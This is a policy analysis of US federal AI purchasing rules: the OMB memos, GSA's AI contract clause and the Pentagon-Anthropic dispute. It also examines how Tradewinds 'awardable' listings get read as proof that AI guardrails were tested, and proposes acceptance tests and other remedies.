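M-25-22, the Vought memorandum on buying AI, passes some of these duties to vendors. For high-impact uses, contracts must ensure compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21. For AI contracts generally, Vought requires terms that give the agency "the ability to regularly monitor and evaluate" the product. The vendor must provide enough access and time for testing, and the contract must set out the vendor's own testing procedures. The contract also must not stop agencies from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests its product or the results. That could spare a second office from repeating the first one's work, though Vought doesn't define "internally".

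These terms have applied to new solicitations since the end of September 2025. Vought sets no fixed penalty, so an agency's remedy depends on what it put in the contract. Common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as word processors, are exempt. The memo therefore might not cover an abuse filter built into an ordinary email program, but it would cover Parapet, whose whole purpose is its AI. GSA still cited both memos on its buying page in late November 2026.

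The third memo, OMB's M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), concerns the content of a model's answers. It implements the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Every new solicitation or order for a large language model must include terms on two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts and must acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

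As a minimum, the agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a summary card describing the model, the system or its data;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

Most vendors probably have the first three already. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the results of bias tests, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and any governance or evaluation tools that come with the product. Agencies should mark the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment" so they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

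OMB acknowledges that this will be harder when an agency buys through a reseller, because getting the information then depends on the developer's cooperation. If the pay office buys Parapet from a reseller, and Parapet runs on another company's language model, both the reseller and Parapet's developer stand between the office and the people who know how that model was trained.

Hickok (2026) criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, though they should do so before using an option to extend a contract. The criticism of self-evaluation seems right for the minimum tier, where a vendor could satisfy every request even if no one outside the company had tested the model.

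OMB's memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In a May letter to its buyers, the Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) made the memo mandatory policy for the whole department, with documentation standards and contractual safeguards. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), an article comparing the Biden and Trump administrations' memos, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for tools that turn broad principles into practical structures and procedures. Without them, individual contracting officers would have to work out for themselves what "truth-seeking" means in a purchase order.

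M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### GSA's AI clause

GSA has done the same for its own contracts with a standard clause, which it rewrote twice. It published the first draft in March 2026, a much-revised one in June, and the final text at the end of September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", an approved departure from GSA's purchasing regulation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause works as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, for which there are no dates yet. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in the revision scheduled for 6 November.

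The final clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. The law firm Wiley lists chatbots, agents and "similar systems" as examples in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Parapet would probably be covered because it uses a language model to read soldiers' messages, but a keyword filter would not be.

The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users ask for facts. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The contractor must report, within seven days, any material change that weakens safety guardrails, worsens performance or increases bias.

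This last duty fills a gap in FedRAMP. If Parapet's maker switched to a cheaper model that cut the tool's catch rate from 96% to 60%, it would have to tell the buyer. On a chatbot that receives 1,000 harmful prompts a year, a week's delay in telling the buyer would let through about seven more of them than usual. But a maker that never measures its tool's catch rate may not know that it has anything to report.

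The clause lets the buyer test a replacement model for itself. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make reasonable efforts to run a new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one. It also treated the government's test questions as government data, which vendors may not use for training. The pay office could run its hidden messages through both versions of Parapet and keep the messages hidden for next time. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the final clause's combination of notice, access to the successor and buyer-run tests, but warns that they will not have GSA's bargaining power. This is one commentator's advice, but it shows how the text could spread beyond government.

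State and local buyers may come under federal purchasing conditions without having to copy them. GSA offers these buyers ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise on the same terms it offers federal agencies, and the March draft defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA.

The hardest question in the drafting was how far down the supply chain the duties should go. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that the duties proposed in June would have reached model developers who had signed nothing with the government or its prime contractor. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A reseller can hardly get a signed commitment from a developer it has no dealings with. Nvidia argued that obligations should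 "follow the data", and GSA largely agreed.

Under the final clause, the duties pass only to suppliers that handle government data. If Parapet's maker sends soldiers' messages to another firm's model, that firm is covered. The developer of a model that the maker downloads and runs on its own servers is not covered, because it never sees the messages. The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, collect their attestations and keep a record of its checks. Suppliers write their own attestations, so each additional company adds paperwork but not necessarily a test.

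Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. If it terminates an order for cause, the contractor may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value, or $15,000 on a $60,000 order for a filter.

| Instrument | Main requirement | Evidence from the vendor | Penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
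| M-25-21 | Minimum risk practices for high-impact AI | Enough information for the agency's impact assessment | The agency must stop or pause the use | In force |
| M-25-22 | Contract terms that allow regular testing | Access for the agency's tests, or detailed results of its own | None fixed | In force |
| M-26-04 | Contract terms on truthfulness and neutrality | Four basic items, more if the agency asks | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation | In force until December 2027 |
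| GSA's clause | Data protection, notice of changes, reasonable efforts at accuracy | Documents on request, attestations from subcontractors | Suspension, termination, capped removal costs | In effect, formal rulemaking still to come |

### Do the rules sell assurance tools?

Vendors hope that purchasing conditions will become safety standards. Dynamo AI tells agencies that they can meet the risk requirements of M-25-21 with its testing product, DynamoEval, and its guardrail, DynamoGuard. Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* argues that agencies need independent evaluation because documents reveal little about how a model behaves after deployment. The point about documents is fair, but M-26-04 does not require independent evaluation.

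The memos help some products more than others. M-25-21 gives agencies a reason to buy governance platforms, because they have to keep an inventory, track waivers and show that each high-impact use meets the minimum, though a small agency could do this in a spreadsheet. M-25-22 creates demand for testing services, at least at agencies without their own testers. GSA's clause creates demand among contractors, who need somewhere to store attestations and a way to detect within days that a new release is worse than the last.

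The four instruments support guardrails less directly than they support other assurance tools. M-26-04 lists guardrails among the controls that an agency may ask about, and a cautious agency may buy one to show that it takes risk seriously. But none of the instruments requires an agency to buy a guardrail or specifies what catch rate or false-alarm rate one must meet. The rules could therefore increase sales of guardrails without improving their quality.

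### Conditions that weaken safeguards

Purchasing conditions can also remove protections. GSA's March draft would have given the government a licence to use AI products "for any lawful Government purpose". Under that licence, an AI system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

If Parapet's maker set it to block detailed questions about suicide methods, an official could have read the draft as forbidding that setting, because it is the maker's own policy. If the pay office chose the same setting, Parapet would be applying the government's policy and the rule would not matter. The draft would have moved control over refusals from the vendor to the agency. This is reasonable where the agency has thought about its policy. The pay office does need a say, because its chatbot must answer a widow who asks about benefits after a suicide. But an agency that never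 wrote a policy would have lost a default protection and had nothing to replace it.

GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Vendors could therefore have kept refusals trained into the chatbot, but would have been more likely to have to switch off a separate filter, which is much easier to do.

The March draft also banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-American entity had developed. One of the best guardrails in the Singaporean researchers' comparison, Qwen3Guard 8B, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so vendors could not have sold a product built on it under the clause. Such a ban applies however well a model performs, though there are security reasons to distrust a foreign model that reads soldiers' messages.

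GSA retreated on both points in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft pulled back from the broad licence, and PSC welcomed a shift towards screening foreign ownership according to risk.

The neutrality rules also create a problem for hate speech filters, which depend on someone's judgement about which statements are hateful, a question on which people disagree along political lines. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". A vendor that cannot tell what an official will consider ideological may decide that a looser filter is less risky.

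### The dispute over lawful use

The defence department has pressed the same demand much harder. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeal court's account, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

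On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. GSA published its first draft clause the same day, and the draft included its own lawful-purpose licence. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) presents the draft as following the "very public breakup" with Anthropic, though the timing alone does not prove that one caused the other.

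According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), the department argues that a supplier's restrictions could interfere with essential military operations and that it need not rely on such a supplier. A commander does not want to find out during an operation that a planned use breaches a software licence. There is also a democratic argument that Congress and the courts, rather than an unelected supplier, should decide what the military may do.

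Anthropic kept only two prohibitions, so it was not objecting to military work in general. One argument for such limits is that a model may be too unreliable for some lawful uses, and its maker is well placed to know its weaknesses. Surveillance laws also predate software that can read millions of messages, so they may permit uses that legislators never considered. A licence term is a crude safeguard because it stops nothing by itself, but dropping it removes one of the few points at which someone outside the department can object.

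Two courts then reached different results on different parts of the dispute. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in Northern California, ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her order, the department may decide that Anthropic's terms make Claude unsuitable and buy something else, but it may not use the dispute to order other agencies to cut ties with the company or to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

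On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's information systems, whether the department or its contractors put it there, posed a national-security risk covered by the law. Anthropic was considering its options after the ruling, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

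As of the start of December 2026, the appeal ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems, so the military pay office cannot build its chatbot on Claude. But GSA lists Claude Enterprise as available to all federal agencies, so a civilian office doing much the same work can order it.

The case also shows a limit to the government's buying power. The department is an enormous customer, and it threatened and then imposed a severe penalty, but the vendor gave up the sale rather than change its terms.

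### Governing by contract

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make the general argument for using purchases to govern AI. They treat procurement as one of four market mechanisms, with insurance, auditing and investors' checks on companies, that should work alongside regulation. Their reasoning is that organisations hold back from AI because they cannot measure its risks, and that better information would reward safer products. They express the value of an AI investment to a cautious buyer as

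RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return the buyer expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return, which measures how uncertain it is, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty.

Suppose an agency expects a chatbot to save $500,000 a year, with a standard deviation of $400,000. If its λ is 1, it subtracts the full standard deviation from the expected saving and values the chatbot at $100,000. If good test results from the vendor reduce the standard deviation to $200,000, the value rises to $300,000, even though the expected saving has not changed. The evidence is worth $200,000 to this buyer, so a vendor has a commercial reason to produce it. A contract condition can start the process by requiring evidence from every vendor at once, so that none has to go first.

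The formula's E(X) counts the buyer's own returns and leaves out harm to other people unless somebody adds it. If the filter misses a soldier's plea for help, for example, the harm to that soldier may never appear in the pay office's accounts. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this important gap and do not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

One objection from lawyers and civil liberties groups is that making rules this way gives the public little say. GSA released its March draft through the Schedule's revision process rather than the usual notice-and-comment procedure for regulations, as Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted. When Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) came out a week later, contractors had seven days left to comment on a clause that would override their commercial licences. The people who will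 use the chatbots had the same deadline and may not have known about the clause.

GSA replies that it listened. It extended the deadline to 3 April, then published the June draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, held listening sessions and took comments until August, receiving more than 75. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed a test for which records about the government's use of AI deserve protection, and the final clause contains something very like it. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, which it did not do. The differences between the March and September texts are good evidence that comments mattered. They are also a reason to consult properly from the start, since without consultation the worst parts of the March draft might have gone straight into contracts.

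The concern about uneven enforcement is harder to answer. Individual officials have wide discretion to interpret phrases such as "reasonable efforts" and "unsolicited ideological content", and they may also decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Will that an official could still use the wording "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor", though he thought the pared-back text left less room for this than earlier drafts. Coverage is also uneven, because the clause applies to GSA's contracts, while three of the four assurance firms that Carahsoft announced in 2026 reach federal buyers through NASA and Army contracts. Two offices could therefore buy the same governance platform with different rights to test it.

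Some discretion is useful because it lets a contracting officer ask more of a vendor whose product handles suicide threats than of one whose product summarises meeting notes. But discretion works better alongside a measurable minimum requirement, such as reporting error rates on a specified set of messages.

The rules also change with the administration. The Biden administration issued M-24-10, its memo on using AI, in March 2024, and M-25-21 replaced it about a year later. The Biden memo on buying AI, which AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* dates to October 2024, lasted six months. A vendor that began redesigning its product to meet that memo might not have finished before it lapsed, and few firms will redesign a product for all their customers to satisfy a rule that may not survive the next election.

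The turnover is less drastic than the dates suggest. AGORA's summary of the October 2024 memo mentions a competitive AI market, cooperation across agencies and risk management, all of which reappear in Vought's replacement. Contracts can also outlast memos. If an agency signs a five-year contract in 2026 with terms based on M-26-04, those terms remain after the memo expires in 2027, unless the parties change them. Politically distinctive conditions, such as ideological neutrality, are the most likely to be dropped, but vendors have the least reason to build those into products for other customers anyway.

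A statute, such as the one that requires the defence department's framework for assessing AI models, is more durable because no administration can withdraw it with a memo. Officials could still carry it out badly.

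## How a listing comes to be read as proof

A contract can require a vendor to supply test results, but officials have little reason to ask for them if they think the product has already passed a government test. Tradewinds can easily give them that impression. Its panel judges a five-minute video, but the public usually learns of the decision from a press release or a website badge whose wording suggests that somebody examined the product.

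### How the wording changes

The official rules are carefully worded. In its announcement to vendors, the CDAO warns that awardable status "does not guarantee any current or future award". Tradewinds used the stronger phrase "assessed and vetted" on an older page, *Your Marketplace for AI/ML, Digital and Data Analytics Solutions*, but explained in the same sentence that the vetting satisfied the government's competition requirements. A reader who remembered only "vetted" would probably assume that the product itself had been vetted.

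The wording is looser in Tradewinds' *Awardable Vendor Media Kit*, an undated booklet for successful vendors that still uses the defence department's old name. Tradewinds congratulates them on meeting "the high standards required to sell to the government", although the panel does not check whether a firm is registered to sell. It calls the badge "a symbol of excellence and trust" and tells vendors that it shows buyers their products "have been assessed and approved". It encourages them to display the badge on websites, in marketing and in product documentation, where an engineer would expect technical facts. Tradewinds adds in its FAQ that the badge has "no restrictions on its use".

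The kit also changes what the panel appears to have assessed. The suggested social media post accurately says that the vendor's "pitch video" is awardable, but the headline of the press-release template calls the company "Awardable". The template also includes ready-made claims that the video "presents an actual use case" and that Fortune 500 companies and government agencies use the firm's products. A vendor whose product is still a laboratory prototype would have to delete both. Every release ends with a paragraph about "complex scoring rubrics", although the rubric is a two-page form with four criteria.

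Tradewinds tells vendors not to call their status a sole-source authorization, meaning permission to buy from one firm without competition, and will ask them to remove any post that does. The kit has no similar warning against implying that somebody tested the product. This is probably an oversight, since a false impression about testing may never come to light, whereas a false claim about sole-source status could cause a contracting officer legal trouble within days. But the sole-source rule shows that Tradewinds can control vendors' wording when it wants to, and Tradewinds also asks to see any release that departs from the template.

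On the marketplace's main page, the CDAO promises "validated, high-impact solutions" that reviewers have "rigorously assessed against federal standards". Engineers usually use "validation" to mean checking that a product meets its users' needs in the setting where they will use it, but the panel has no users or setting to check against. The federal standards named in the CDAO's rules are mostly laws about competition.

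### What Jozu announced

Jozu sells security and governance software that packages AI models, signs them cryptographically and controls how organisations deploy them. In February 2026 Jozu announced that it had become Awardable, which it said meant that its product "has met rigorous evaluation standards and is ready for rapid acquisition". The claim about acquisition is accurate, but the claim about standards misleads readers who don't know that the standards apply to a pitch rather than to the product itself.

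Jozu also described what the panel liked, and its description follows the Tradewinds rubric closely.

| What the panel praised, according to Jozu | Matching criterion | A test that would check the product |
|---|---|---|
| A "precise articulation" of the problem | Defining the Problem | None needed |
| Secure packaging, signing and control over deployment | Accelerating the Mission | Alter a signed model and see whether the system refuses to run it |
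| Standard packages and scanning for threats specific to AI | Advancing the State of the Art | Plant malicious code in 100 models, mix them with clean ones and count the misses and false alarms |
| A simple subscription | Business Model | None needed |

The panel's procedure includes neither of the tests in the last column. Yet Jozu wrote that evaluators "noted that Jozu enables" secure packaging and the rest, which makes the company's claim sound like the panel's finding. The reviewers may have written exactly that, or only that Jozu said so. The public cannot tell, because the panel's comments go only to the vendor and government buyers.

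None of this suggests that Jozu's product is poor. Signing files is a well-established technique, and Jozu's chief operating officer, Jesse Williams, sensibly says that defence organisations need to know that "the model they deploy is the model they tested". But somebody still has to test the model. A signature on Parapet's language model could show that nobody had swapped the file since its maker signed it, but the signature would be just as valid if the model missed 40% of abusive messages.

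Other listings have led to similar wording. PMI, a professional body for project managers, calls its course and certification in managing AI "pre-vetted". Intelligence Community News' *Redhorse IDPaaS assessed “Awardable” in Tradewinds*, about a data platform, said that awardable products "have completed technical evaluation". That phrase is correct in procurement, where a technical evaluation can be a judgement of a written proposal or, as here, a video, but people outside the field are likely to imagine laboratory testing. Much of the misreading may come from this difference in meaning rather than from any wish to deceive.

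### Why buyers don't correct it

A buyer could discover most of this with a data scientist and two spare weeks, but many buyers have neither. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases in depth at the defence, homeland security and veterans' departments and GSA. Some officials told GAO that they struggled to get access to technical experts who could evaluate contractors' proposals, and that AI costs were hard to understand. Vendors also drove some of the purchases by introducing AI capabilities to agencies that had not begun a new contract to find them.

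GAO found that the four agencies did not regularly collect and share what they learned. It reviewed 44 AI contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, according to the trade news site FedScoop. It recommended that each agency require its officials to collect lessons systematically, and all four agreed. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* described the alternative as "solving the same problems one acquisition at a time". If one office discovers that a listed guardrail cannot read soldiers' slang, the next office may see the guardrail's badge without learning of the problem. GAO studied AI purchases in general, so its findings describe the conditions in which buyers read listings, not how often they misread them.

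The CDAO's acquisition guide makes it easy for a hurried official to do no research beyond watching a product's video. In a sample memo on market research, the official writes that the decision to buy came "after reviewing their video in the marketplace" and concludes that "no further market research was necessary." A second sample calls the product "commercially proven", although the space for its name is still blank. In a set of model emails, the two sides go from first contact on 10 January to an agreed price on 18 January, with several in-depth discussions and no trial. These are only examples, and the CDAO tells officials to follow local rules and seek legal advice where required. But officials tend to take a template as a guide to how much effort is normal, and these samples don't include running the product.

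Vendors have an incentive not to correct the impression that a listing is proof. Tradewinds tells them that buyers are "much more likely to be interested in pre-assessed technologies". SBCC's *Tradewinds Solution Marketplace (TSM)*, a vendor's guide for its own customers, says that the paperwork is "typically just a summary of mission need, intended use, and acquisition approach". If Parapet's maker added to its press release that no government body had tested the filter, only Parapet would look untested, even though the same is true of most of its rivals.

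The marketplace's managers also have an incentive not to encourage more testing, because it would make their published figures look worse. The CDAO's main page reports contract value ($5.41 billion by September 2026), the number of government bodies taking part (196) and the numbers of products submitted and listed. For 2025, it reports 80 awards worth $1.753 billion, 221 firms new to the department and a median of 45 days to award a contract. None of these figures shows how many of the products worked. If every buyer in 2025 had added a two-week trial before the award, the median would have risen to 59 days, and any product that failed its trial would have reduced the number of awards.

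Each person can also reasonably believe testing is someone else's job. The panel's reviewers expect a buyer to look at the product later, while the buyer already has on file a document called an evaluation. The contracting and security officials have their own checks. All of them may do their jobs properly without anyone counting the messages the filter misses.

This mistake can lead even a sensible official to skip a test worth running. Suppose an untested filter has a 30% chance of a serious fault, a filter that has passed a government test has a 5% chance, and a fault would cost the pay office $100,000. The office can spend $10,000 on a test that would reveal the fault. An official who knows that nobody has tested the filter expects the test to save $30,000 and runs it. An official who thinks the panel tested it expects to save only $5,000 and skips it. With these numbers, an official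 would skip the test if they were more than 80% sure that the panel had already run one.

### When testing is somebody's duty

An audit of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows what can happen when responsibility is clearer. The department's inspector general's office (VA OIG) examined its AI between October 2025 and February 2026, and published *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) in June. Clinical staff were using two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. FedScoop reported that the department had provided them without proper oversight or safeguards, which created "risks for patient safety". The department had classed a third tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts clinical notes, as high-impact, and this triggered pre-deployment testing and human oversight.

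The audit is useful here because the same department handled its tools differently depending on a label that carried duties, and an awardable badge creates no duty to test. However, the audit covered general chat tools rather than assurance products, and it was not about marketplaces.

The VA OIG also found no reporting mechanism designed to identify safety events related to AI-generated documentation. In an organisation without one, a guardrail could fail for months and leave no record for an auditor to find. The inspectors made three recommendations on oversight, safeguards and monitoring. The department's health chief accepted two and agreed with the other in principle.

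### Two cases about unsupported claims

Regulators have acted against sellers of other safety and compliance technology for claims they could not support. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, brought a case against Evolv, a maker of AI-powered weapons scanners. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners. The FTC alleged that Evolv had promised they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

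According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used it to stab a student. After the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%. The scanners also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. Evolv's customers discovered this trade-off between missed threats and false alarms after signing contracts that generally ran for several years. A guardrail buyer faces the same trade-off.

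The second part of the complaint most closely parallels a misread listing. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, explains that Evolv advertised a report from a sports security centre as "third party validation" from a "fully independent" tester. The FTC alleged that, without telling customers, Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* cites a BBC report that Evolv had also made untrue claims of testing and approval by the UK government.

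Evolv settled, and the order bars it from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy or any test results. It must also let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. All five commissioners voted for the settlement, but they disagreed about the cancellations. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) argued that the FTC had no power to create a right to cancel that the contracts did not contain. Ferguson supported the remedy but placed it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. In either view, the FTC could not have used that part of the law to get the schools' money back. Many schools apparently kept the scanners anyway, judging by the headline of Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. Enforcement after a sale is therefore a poor substitute for testing a product before it is sold.

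The other case concerned accessiBe, whose software plug-in is supposed to make websites usable by people with disabilities. The company said the plug-in could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a technical standard. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement promising compliance "in 48 hours for only $490 per year". The FTC alleged that in a number of cases the plug-in had failed to fix basic components such as menus, headings and tables. In its January 2025 announcement, the FTC also alleged that accessiBe had made articles and reviews on other websites look independent without disclosing its connections to the reviewers. The FTC's final order requires the company to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming compliance without evidence.

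The accessiBe case shows that buying a compliance product may not protect the buyer from lawsuits. According to Fredrikson, scores of accessiBe's customers have been sued over allegations that their websites were inaccessible. An agency that buys a guardrail to show that it takes safety seriously could end up in a similar position, having bought the product but still running a chatbot that harms people.

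Both comparisons are imperfect. The two companies settled, so no trial tested the FTC's allegations. The FTC accused them of making false or unsupported claims, whereas a vendor that fills in the Tradewinds template mostly repeats a government programme's wording. The Tradewinds panel is also more independent than Evolv's testers allegedly were, since vendors neither design the assessment nor edit the result. Federal contracting officers also have lawyers and can ask for the panel's written comments, which a school principal choosing a scanner could not do.

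Guardrails are also more worrying because their failures can be harder to detect. A missed knife may be discovered when someone uses it, and anyone can check a website against the accessibility guidelines. But if a filter misses a soldier's threat of suicide, the soldier may never learn that the filter existed, and no public standard specifies how many such messages it should catch.

The harm from mistaking an AI assurance tool's listing for a test is so far inferred. The audits show that buyers lack experts and sometimes deploy AI without safeguards, and the FTC cases show that customers buy safety products based on claims that may be unsupported. Neither the audits nor the cases document a guardrail or governance platform that failed after a buyer made this mistake. Such failures are reasonable to expect, but it is unknown how many there are or how much harm they cause.

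### What defenders can say

Tradewinds chose the word "approved" for the badge and the CDAO chose "validated" for the front page, so they can hardly blame vendors or buyers for taking those words at face value. The marketplace's defenders can reply that nobody offered the listing as a certificate, since the CDAO never promises a test in its rules and the approved description of the marketplace uses the words "pitch videos". This reply is a good defence of the rules but a weaker one of the publicity.

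The other main defence is that compulsory testing would shut out small firms. Suppose a proper test costs $40,000, as in the earlier comparison of certification schemes. A large defence contractor would hardly notice the fee, but a five-person company would have to pay it before it had any government customers, and most listings may never lead to a sale. In 2025, 221 firms were new to the department, and there might have been far fewer if testing had been compulsory. Testing all 4,509 submissions received by September 2026 at that price would have cost about $180 million, much of it spent on products that nobody wanted to buy.

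These figures are a strong argument against testing at the point of entry but don't rule out testing at the point of sale. At the same price, a test for each of the 80 awards in 2025 would have cost $3.2 million, or less than 0.2% of the awards' total value. The buyer could pay, so a small vendor would face no fee. A $40,000 test would still be absurd for a $50,000 pilot, so the amount of testing has to match the size of the order and the harm a failure could do.

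### Remedies

The easiest remedy is for Tradewinds to put a sentence under the badge, such as "Experts assessed a video. They did not test the product." Tradewinds already supplies approved wording and asks vendors to take down false claims about sole-source status, so it could add a rule to the same page of the kit against implying that a product's performance was tested. It would also have to stop promising unrestricted use of the badge, or vendors could crop the sentence out. The label would stop buyers who cannot run a test themselves from thinking that somebody else had run one, but it would not give them a way to test the product.

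An expiry date would help when a product changes after its assessment, but reassessing every video each year would add about 60% to the panels' work. Submissions rose by 2,125 between November 2025 and September 2026, or about 213 a month, and reassessing the 1,559 listed products would add about 130 a month. Each reassessment would produce only a new opinion of a video. It would be simpler to print the assessment date and product version on the badge, and remove the listing if the vendor does not confirm the details each year.

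Published test results would do more for buyers. Each entry in the library could have a space for the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, the version, the date and the source of the test messages. The space would read "no independent test" by default, so no vendor would be excluded. The Evolv case suggests also recording who paid the tester, who designed the test, and whether the vendor could change the report. Without those details, vendors would soon fill the space with advertising, as many did with their FactSheets. Agencies could add results from their own tests, which would also be a practical way to share the lessons GAO wants them to collect.

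Unlike these three measures, an acceptance test written into the order obliges someone to find out whether a filter works for soldiers, because the vendor's payment depends on it. The CDAO's guide already recommends something similar for prototypes, which is that the agreement should state what counts as success before the department moves on to production. But the guide also describes a fixed-payment method under which the vendor is paid for completing tasks, "not based on the success of the technology". That may be right for research, but the buyer of a finished guardrail would have to pay for it even if it didn't work.

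On a $60,000 order, the pay office could pay Parapet's maker $15,000 on delivery and the other $45,000 once the filter passes a test. The test might require Parapet to catch at least 285 of 300 abusive messages that the vendor has never seen, and to block no more than 20 of 1,000 ordinary ones. If the messages are a fair sample of what soldiers write, a filter that catches 97% of abuse would fail the abusive-message part about one time in 50, so a good vendor runs little risk. A filter that catches 90% would pass that part less than one time in 500.

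The contract should also limit retests. A filter that catches 93% of abuse is below the office's standard, but it has about a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck. If its maker could try five times on fresh messages without improving the filter, the chance of passing at least once would rise to roughly 40%. Allowing one retest, after the maker has explained what it changed, would be fair to a vendor with a fixable fault. If the filter fails again, the office should be free to return it and keep the $45,000.
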